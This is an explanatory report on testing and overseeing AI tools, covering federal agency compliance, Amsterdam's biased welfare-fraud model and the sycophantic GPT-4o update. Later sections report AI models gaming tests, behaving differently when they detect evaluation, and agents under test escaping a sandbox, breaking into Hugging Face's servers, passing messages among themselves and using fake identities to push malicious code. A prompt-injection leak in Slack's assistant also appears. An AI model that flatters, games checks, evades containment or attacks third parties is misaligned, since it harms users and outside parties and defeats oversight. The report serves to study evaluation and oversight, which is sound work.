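Reporters contacted 28 agencies after the deadline for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs showed the most progress, having filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment.

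Other agencies reduced the number of tools subject to the rules by reclassifying them. The Department of Energy no longer counted two deployed products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact tool did not yet meet all the requirements. These changes may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But outsiders would need an agency's reasons to tell whether it had corrected a mistake or found a loophole, because the tool is no longer subject to the rules in either case.

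NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact tool had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring procedures as in progress. The State Department retired one high-impact tool that had been in a pilot and gave no information about appeals for its other two. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the requirements, and listed a single high-impact use, a program that removes personal information from documents.

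The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and search a database for a biometric match. The department had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though agencies had known about the deadline for a year and about similar requirements for two.

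Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one that excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so the tool presumably didn't need a waiver.

### Changes to tools and changes to records

The rolled-back tools at Veterans Affairs are the best evidence that the rule changed what agencies use. They made up only about 4% of the department's deployed high-impact tools, and the inventory doesn't show why the department rolled them back. They may have failed a test, or staff may have run out of time to finish the paperwork. For the tools that stayed in use, a completed testing field shows that the department reported a test, but to judge the testing, a reader would also need to know the pass mark, the result and any repairs that followed.

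A low count of high-impact uses isn't necessarily evasion. The Small Business Administration identified none. According to FedScoop, it had earlier told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that by March 2025 all 21 uses on an internal 2024 list had been paused or retired, or had never been deployed.

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found that only one had documents describing its testing. Managers told the auditors that they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the procedures. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS used AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

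In response, the IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact tools by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Under M-25-21, it should have stopped using any tool that had neither an assessment nor a waiver by April. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the inspector general had also found the IRS's chatbot data too unreliable to determine whether the chatbots worked well.

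Agencies can complete the required records without showing how well their tools work. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the GAO found all the required information in Homeland Security's January inventory, but the entries contained little about how well immigration enforcement tools performed. Ho and colleagues found a similar gap in the department's business case for maintaining a system that selects travellers and cargo for inspection. The system exceeded its targets on every measure, including uptime and the value of drugs seized, but the measures did not include accuracy or the rate of false positives.

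So far, the rule seems to have changed agencies' records more than their tools. The records still matter, because auditors can't check an undocumented test. To find out whether testing improves the tools, OMB could require agencies to publish each tool's main test result, the standard it had to meet and the corrective action taken.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The evidence about a tool from Amsterdam is much better, because the city gave its documents, its code and several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) tells the story of the tool, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) gives the technical findings.

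Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

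The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. It gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

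The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The data could also contain the caseworkers' prejudices, as in the housing-benefit example. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

### The Participation Council's objection

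In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people on welfare. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop those that might introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the members called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. They considered it disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

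The city went ahead, with approval from its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte. The project's manager thought the council was too emotional about the benefits system ever to agree, but that explanation leaves out the council's question of whether the city should score applicants at all, which a test of the model's accuracy can't answer. The elected city council, which could have debated that question, heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

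### The bias and the correction

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The figures below compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
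| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off on this measure and 70% worse off on the false positive rate, in the third row. Dutch applicants did worse in the last row, because measures of bias conflict when base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. A smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were therefore innocent people whom the model could wrongly flag, so the gap looked smaller on the city's measure than on the false positive rate.

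The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Unusually, the city ran the same analysis on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the opposite among the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and faulty applications, and the gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared.

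As a side effect, the correction substantially increased both the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and an existing disadvantage for full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. But internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city approved a pilot.

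### What the live pilot revealed

The pilot ran for several months in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. An enforcement officer first checked whether the flag was justified, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register.

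Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them. It was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. The bias also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that it also disadvantaged applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

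The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low. A model trained on data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation will overestimate how many ordinary applicants do. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias reversed.

Some of that reversal may have been chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 300 of the 1,600 applicants, and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 165 women and 135 men. A model with no sex bias would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in ten. With fewer wrong flags, chance would be an even more likely explanation. The pilot was therefore weak evidence that the corrected model was biased against women, but it also didn't give the city the evidence of fairness it had needed.

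The earlier tests had measured the correction on the same applications that had exposed the fault, so they could not establish that it would work for new applicants. A silent trial on incoming applications could have tested this, and would probably have revealed the excessive flags before anyone faced an unnecessary investigation. The city could have had staff recheck a sample without consequences, as it had for the first model.

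A silent trial would also have kept the caseworkers' decisions available for comparison. The investigation's two accounts differ on whether the pilot did this. In the Pulitzer Center's version, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the old screening, which left the city unable to compare the two on the same applicants.

### The decision to stop

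The project team wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Given how small the pilot was, the stronger reason for ending it is that Smart Check had not delivered the benefits meant to justify its risks.

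The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

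### Appeals and feedback

M-25-21 lets an agency extend an existing appeals process to decisions made with AI rather than create a separate one. OMB suggests gathering feedback by watching people use the system, surveying them after a transaction, asking for public comments and holding hearings.

Appeals and feedback can also reveal subgroups to test, as the charity's report about recent movers did in the benefits example. But a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a tool works, because many people who are wronged never complain. None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that AI played a part in their case, and people who don't know this will find it hard to challenge the tool. A delay may also be over before an appeal begins.

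Feedback is most useful while an agency can still change its plans. Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council two years into the project and accepted its advice on variables but not on whether to continue. An agency should decide in advance who will answer objections to the whole project, and publish the answers, so that the people most affected can do more than help adjust a tool they oppose.

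### The case for continuing evaluation

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should keep evaluating a tool for as long as they use it and measure its effect on the public programme it serves. Benchmarks, red teaming, impact assessments and audits have no control group, so they can't establish that a tool caused an improvement. A randomised trial with Colorado's labour department tested generative AI for helping staff gather facts for benefit claims. Staff liked the tool and the results looked better than past performance, but the trial found no time saving compared with the control group. The tool may have made different reviewers' work more consistent.

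OMB's memoranda are a fragile basis for this work because any administration can withdraw them. Ho and colleagues would rely more on existing law. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and report results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires plans for evaluating significant programmes, and procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes, tests and continuing quality checks from suppliers. Under their proposal, every AI project would have performance measures, agencies could use contracts to require closer quality monitoring, and the tools with the highest stakes would undergo randomised trials or rigorous pilots.

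These laws have not guaranteed good evaluation. Some agencies set targets they knew they could meet. Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses that affected people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. Ho and colleagues accept this criticism but say the laws can work if agencies specify outcomes, give evaluators access to data and impose consequences when a tool fails.

The main objection to this testing is that it costs money and delays useful tools. Ho and colleagues respond that testing makes suppliers compete on performance instead of marketing, and that clear goals make it cheaper to improve a product. This is mostly a prediction, though the Colorado trial gives it some support, because without a control group the department could easily have paid for time savings that did not exist.

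The cost of delay depends on whether the tool works. Amsterdam spent roughly €535,000 on Smart Check, including Deloitte's fee. The extra year of testing that the team wanted would have cost €2.4 million in lost savings, more than four times that amount, if the city's forecast had been right. But the pilot produced no evidence to support the forecast. An agency that expects a tool to help can introduce it in randomly chosen offices first, so that some people benefit sooner while the other offices serve as a control group.

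Finding people to do the evaluation may be harder. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time employees dedicated to evaluation. A federal unit that had completed more than 120 evaluations across government since 2015 could have shared the work, but it no longer exists.

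## Chatbots and the limits of testing before release, from 2025

Not every bad release results from a shortage of evaluators. OpenAI used automated tests, expert testers and a trial with real users before it updated its chatbot, ChatGPT, in April 2025, but the version it released was so sycophantic that the company had to withdraw it within days.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then the default model in ChatGPT, a service about 500 million people were using every week. To make such an update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. Part of the training involves scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

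The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

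OpenAI had run four main kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it involved | What it showed about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Long conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
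| Safety evaluations | Mainly tests for harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which they did not measure |
| A/B test | A small share of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

Some expert testers were worried about a change in tone and style, but none reported sycophancy by name. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable figures, and it later described its decision to go with the figures as "the wrong call".

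The testers had the competence for effective challenge, as the 2011 banking guidance defined it, but not the influence. A failed safety evaluation could block a release, but OpenAI used its measures of problems such as hallucination (made-up facts) and deception more to track progress. It had no rule for what to do when an experienced tester felt uneasy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the following two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

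OpenAI's two accounts differ on what the mistake was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, describes only a training error, in which OpenAI gave too much weight to short-term feedback. It doesn't mention the testers' doubts. The second, published on 2 May, adds that OpenAI had a warning before the release and overrode it.

In the second account, OpenAI also said it would start explicitly approving the model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block one. It committed to blocking a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B test looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle,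 and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI made these promises within eight days of the release, and neither account can show whether it kept them. Neither gives a number for how much sycophancy would block a launch, so an outsider would have trouble checking. The most convincing evidence would be a later update that OpenAI delayed because testers objected, even though its metrics looked good. Sycophancy scores for successive versions, measured the same way each time, would also help.

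### How approval can hide a harm

Suppose the benefits agency offers applicants a chatbot that explains the rules. In 95% of conversations, the applicant asks an ordinary question, and 70% of these applicants approve of the answer, whether it comes from the old version of the chatbot or the new one. In the other 5%, the applicant says something false, for example that an adult son's wages don't count towards household income. The old version corrects the mistake, and 40% of these applicants approve. The new version agrees with them, and 80% approve.

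Overall approval rises from 68.5% to 70.5%, entirely because of the wrong answers. Applicants who rely on them may later have to repay money they have already spent, but they don't know that when they rate the answers.

The agency could expose the fault with 20 scripted conversations in which the applicant says something false, because the new version would agree every time. In the trial, about 8,300 conversations on each version would give the agency a four in five chance of detecting the two-point rise, but adding more would only make it surer that applicants prefer the worse version.

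OpenAI's A/B test had another weakness. Among other things, it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had used in training. The test was therefore partly checking whether training had improved those ratings, when training on them was the problem. A team that adds a new signal to training should judge the result by a measure that the training didn't use.

In its first account, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help in the benefits example, where the applicant is unlikely to stay satisfied once the repayment demand arrives. It would help less with someone who comes to rely on flattery and stays happy with it, so OpenAI would still need to measure the harm directly.

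### Regression tests

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases on every new version to check that nothing has broken. The evaluation team tested the repaired benefits tool this way.

The total score can be misleading. Suppose the old chatbot fails 50 of 1,000 questions and the new one fails 45. The new version may have fixed 35 of the old failures and introduced 30 new ones. If the old failures were clumsy sentences and the new ones are wrong appeal deadlines, the agency should reject the update. Testers therefore need to read the new failures, and may want a list of questions that no version is allowed to get wrong.

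Chatbots also vary their answers to the same question, so one run per question isn't enough. If a fault appears in 10% of answers to a question, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, and twenty runs will miss it about 12% of the time.

A regression set can catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. OpenAI's fixed tests were extensive, but none was designed to catch sycophancy. After an incident, the team should turn the conversations that went wrong into new cases, with variations, so that the tests catch the same fault if it returns. It should also hide some cases from the developers, so that they can't tune the tool to pass them.

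### Staged release and the decision to stop

Staged release limits the number of people a missed fault can affect. The agency might give the new chatbot to 1% of applicants for a week, then to 10% for two weeks, and then to everyone. It should choose them at random, because volunteers would probably be keener on chatbots than other applicants, and their results would look too good.

Before the first stage, the agency should set the limits at which it will stop or pause. It could stop immediately if the chatbot reveals one applicant's data to another, and pause if staff checking a daily sample by hand confirm false statements in more than 2% of it. Someone with the authority to act on these limits must be on duty, or nobody will respond until the next meeting when a limit is exceeded.

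Frequent checks increase the number of false alarms. If a team compares two identical versions after each of ten equal batches of conversations, using the usual 5% level each time, it has about a 19% chance of finding a difference at some point. That error rate is too high to justify announcing an improvement. A false alarm about harm does much less damage, since the agency only pauses a release that turns out to be fine, so it can reasonably use a looser standard for stopping than for going ahead.

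One per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was about five million people a week. Had OpenAI paused the update's release at 1%, it would probably have received enough complaints to recognise the problem, with 99% of users unaffected. But the pause would have helped only if someone had read the complaints, because the aggregate figures from an earlier A/B test with a small group of users had shown no sign of trouble.

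### Rollback

OpenAI's two-step withdrawal is a useful example to follow. A quick change to the system prompt partly fixed the problem while the company carried out the slower return to the old version. Neither step could undo the effects of earlier conversations, such as a user quitting a job with the chatbot's encouragement. A rollback plan should therefore include a way to find and tell the people who received bad answers. The benefits agency could do this from its records, but a company whose users are anonymous may not be able to.

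Rollback is harder for a deployer whose chatbot runs on another company's model. The supplier may have withdrawn the old version, or the deployer may have rebuilt its own software around the new one. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of the companies had replaced the model inside a system already in use. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the swap itself, and 36% needed over a month. Only 13% found it almost as easy as changing a setting.

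The survey asked about moving to a new model, but moving back may be just as slow if the surrounding software has changed since. The agency should therefore keep the old version running until the new one has completed its last stage, and ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep the old version available until then.

### Why good test results don't carry over

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica about an agent that made a simple database roughly six times faster. The database passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, and the agent had written code that calculated the expected value for each test request.

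Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps behind such failures. A requirement gap exists when a written specification leaves out something its authors need. In this case, nobody had written that a database must keep what users put into it. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real use, where users store data that no one can predict. Closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other. OpenAI had something like both problems. Its published principles discouraged sycophancy, but its release tests didn't measure it or reflect how people had begun to use the product.

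OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A test script contains only the questions its author expects, whereas users ask incomplete questions, misread answers, get annoyed and try again, or discuss a divorce over 60 messages. Scripted tests can therefore produce risk scores that are too high or too low, as happened in NIST's ARIA pilot. NIST has since started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first version has few datasets and tasks, so people should not assume that its scores predict performance in every real application.

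The tool can also change after the test. A chatbot that searches an agency's documents may answer differently after someone adds a document, even if the model is the same. In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) recommends listing in every test record the changes that require a rerun. In one of Kota's tests, the team hides a harmless marker phrase in a private document and puts an instruction in a public one. It then asks the assistant a question likely to retrieve both documents. The marker must not appear in an answer, a link or anything else that leaves the system. The team repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the search index, the access rules or the way the assistant displays links.

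Security researchers at PromptArmor demonstrated this kind of leak in a controlled test of Slack's AI assistant. Text in a public channel caused the assistant to put private information into a link. Slack released a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' data. A test of the model alone would have missed the fault, which arose from the combination of search, permissions and links.

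### When a model recognises the test

Some language models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or an implausibly easy chance to break the rules. A model's training data may also include published test questions. If a model follows the rules more carefully when it detects these clues, its test results will make it look safer than it is. The agent in Stoica's story did something related but simpler, since it could exploit a pattern in the data without recognising that it was being tested.

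Evaluators have several ways to check whether a model notices that it is being tested. The easiest is to count how often its written reasoning mentions a test. This count will be too low if the model notices without writing it down, and a mention doesn't prove that noticing changed the model's behavior. Another method is to show the model a mixture of test conversations and real ones and ask it to tell them apart. This measures the model's ability to recognize tests, which it may not use during an actual evaluation.

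The most informative method is to give the model the same tasks with and without signs that it is being tested. Suppose an assistant that drafts letters for caseworkers breaks a privacy rule in eight of 400 tasks (2%) when the signs are obvious, and in 24 of 400 (6%) when they are removed. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A report based only on the tasks with obvious signs would give a third of the rate found without them.

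This comparison can still fail, because both sets are tests and a model that recognised both might behave well in both. A small difference could mean that the clues don't matter or that the evaluators failed to remove them. Tasks built from real past conversations, with personal details replaced, are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The agency can also check a sample of the assistant's real letters after release. If the assistant breaks the privacy rule in 6% of those letters but did so in only 2% of the sandbox tests, the sandbox result was misleading, whatever the reason.

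### FRAME's panels of users

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a plan by the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) to make the variety of users part of the test. Virginia State University hosts the project, and Civitaas Insights, with which both Schwartz and Waters are affiliated, manages it.

FRAME's testing sandbox would run the same scenarios with human users and with an automatic script that puts them to the chatbot. Thousands of people would work remotely through realistic tasks, using a commercial AI tool as they normally do. They would report what they did with the answers, including when they changed them, ignored them or gave up. The system would also log details such as how many steps they took and whether they went back to their old way of working. People and a language model would then classify both sets of records using the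 same rubrics.

This design allows two comparisons. If the scripted runs go well and the panel's do not, the problem is probably how people use the tool. If the human and automatic classifications disagree, the model grader may be unreliable for that task. For the benefits chatbot, scripted runs might show that 95% of answers list the right documents, while only 60% of panel members end up with the right documents. The agency would then know to improve the layout of the answers before paying for a more accurate model.

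In FRAME, Schwartz and Waters plan to turn the results into six groups of measures: who uses a tool, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation and longer-term social effects. They deliberately leave the formulas open until trials have validated them, so an agency can't yet use one of these measures as a pass mark in a contract.

The tasks are also stand-ins for real ones. A panel member with an imaginary rent problem loses nothing if the chatbot is wrong, so they may check its answers less carefully than an anxious applicant would. Or they may check more carefully, because the study asks for a report. Schwartz and Waters accept that studying severe emotional dependence directly would be unethical and propose safer substitutes, but warn that unvalidated substitutes can mislead. In this respect FRAME complements a hospital's silent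 trial, which uses real cases.

Sponsors can pay for trials of the tools they use and choose the questions, but Schwartz and Waters say that the university's policies, rather than sponsors' preferences, govern the methods and the decision to publish. This will matter most when a sponsor's own product does badly.

So far FRAME is only a design. The white paper reports no trials, and Virginia State University's *FRAME* page lists no findings. The evidence for the general approach comes from other work. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which employees using generative AI took on more tasks instead of gaining free time, and their work became more intense and fragmented. Scoring the model alone could not have revealed this. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that the ARIA pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, which shows that a scheme of this kind can operate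 on a small scale.

### How often tools pass and then fail

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed businesses several times in 2026 about AI features that passed internal tests and then failed. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) covers the June survey. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives the August results, and Kota gives the October results.

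| Survey | Respondents | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 50% of all respondents had a feature pass internal tests and then fail a customer in the past year; about half of these had it happen more than once |
| August | 140 | 61% of those whose organisations test before release had at least one such failure in the past year |
| October | Kota gives no number | 42% of those who test before release had failures slip past testing, and about half of those reached customers |

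These percentages are shares of different groups. In June, 8% of respondents ran no tests before release, so the share among those that did was about 54%. If "half" refers to companies rather than failures, the October figures imply that about a fifth of the companies that test had a failure reach customers. A fall from 61% to about 21% in two months is hard to believe when each survey looks back over a year, so the questions or the respondents must have differed. Kota also puts the usual range in VentureBeat's surveys at 42% to 52%, which excludes the August result.

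The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. The margin of error for a random sample of 157, about eight percentage points, doesn't account for that. In June, 54% of larger companies reported failures, compared with 48% of smaller ones, but with only 57 larger companies in the sample, the difference could easily be due to chance.

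The surveys also can't measure how often testing misses a fault, because a company that released 200 features and had one failure gives the same answer to the question as a company that released two and had one. Companies that watch their products closely will also discover more failures than those that don't. Judging by the surveys, though, such failures seem common enough for any organisation releasing AI features to plan for them.

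Plumb also reports growing caution about letting agents change live software based on automated tests alone. Among organisations that deploy agents, the share that allowed this or was building towards it fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. The fall also appeared among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, and Plumb takes this as a sign that it wasn't caused by a different mix of respondents. But the share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Such a large change in software use within a month is implausible, which makes it more likely that the two samples differed.

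Many organisations would be slow to notice a failure after release. In the June survey, according to VentureBeat, 51% monitored only whether an agent was working, using measures such as speed, cost and error messages, while 23% automatically checked whether its answers were right. The first group would not have noticed a problem with the flattering GPT-4o, because its replies arrived promptly and without error messages.

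## When the test itself caused harm, 2026

An agent can act on other people's systems during testing. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company, and an agent being tested at a British government institute tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code. In both cases, the evaluators were trying to find out how dangerous the models were.

### Why testing an agent is different

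Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent whose first attempt fails can change its approach within the same run. It can make a new plan, write itself a tool, look elsewhere for information or hand part of the work to another agent. Ordinary software that fails a test keeps the same approach until a programmer changes it. Testers usually give an agent a goal without prescribing the method, so it may try any method that could succeed, including one that takes it outside the test environment.

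An escape that is unlikely in a single run can become likely over many runs. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping in each run, the chance of at least one escape in 5,000 independent runs is over 99%.

Evaluators may also switch off safeguards. Developers usually release a model with classifiers, which filter out dangerous activity. If a classifier stops a model from breaking into a test system, evaluators can't tell whether the model had the skill to do it. Lu, who works at Australia's national science agency, compares testing conditions without safeguards to those in production, where people use the tool for its intended work.

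| | During evaluation | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | New training may have produced abilities that nobody expected and existing controls can't handle | Earlier tests provide evidence, but only for the conditions they covered |
| Safeguards | Evaluators may relax some of them | All of them stay on |
| Position of controls | An outer boundary must protect the real world even when controls inside it are off | Controls at several layers check permissions and block unsafe actions |
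| Observation | Evaluators watch how a failure develops, and may record risky runs in more detail | Staff watch for unsafe behaviour and can review records while the system keeps working |
| Intervention | A failure may continue if it stays contained; the run stops if the outer boundary is at risk, monitoring fails or the run reaches a set limit | Controls block unsafe activity, and staff escalate it or shut the system down, depending on the risk |

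Letting a failure continue during a test makes sense only if the sandbox's outer boundary contains it. In July, OpenAI's boundary failed, and the British institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers it uses in its products. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

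From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold solutions or other material that would help with their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the platform's live systems.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected separate activity by agents inside the company's own infrastructure. Staff traced this activity to the evaluation and connected the two incidents on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. Without the activity on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the connection.

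OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, told Hugging Face, cut off most of the research environment's network access and later removed the compromised service from that environment. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also used exposed credentials to get into accounts at other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

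There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software service. They took the service offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later agents were getting out through a different flaw.

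The first repair would probably have passed a retest, because the agents next used a different flaw from the one responders had fixed. The underlying weakness was that agents could reach a service with internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Addressing the misaligned strategies requires changes to training as well as stronger barriers.

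*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes related incidents at Meta and Anthropic, where misconfigured test environments gave models internet access they weren't supposed to have.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In late July it gave agents a challenge that included finding protected data in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times, using seven models and two versions of the network. AISI had turned off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's own systems, and none tried to break out of these machines.

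AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

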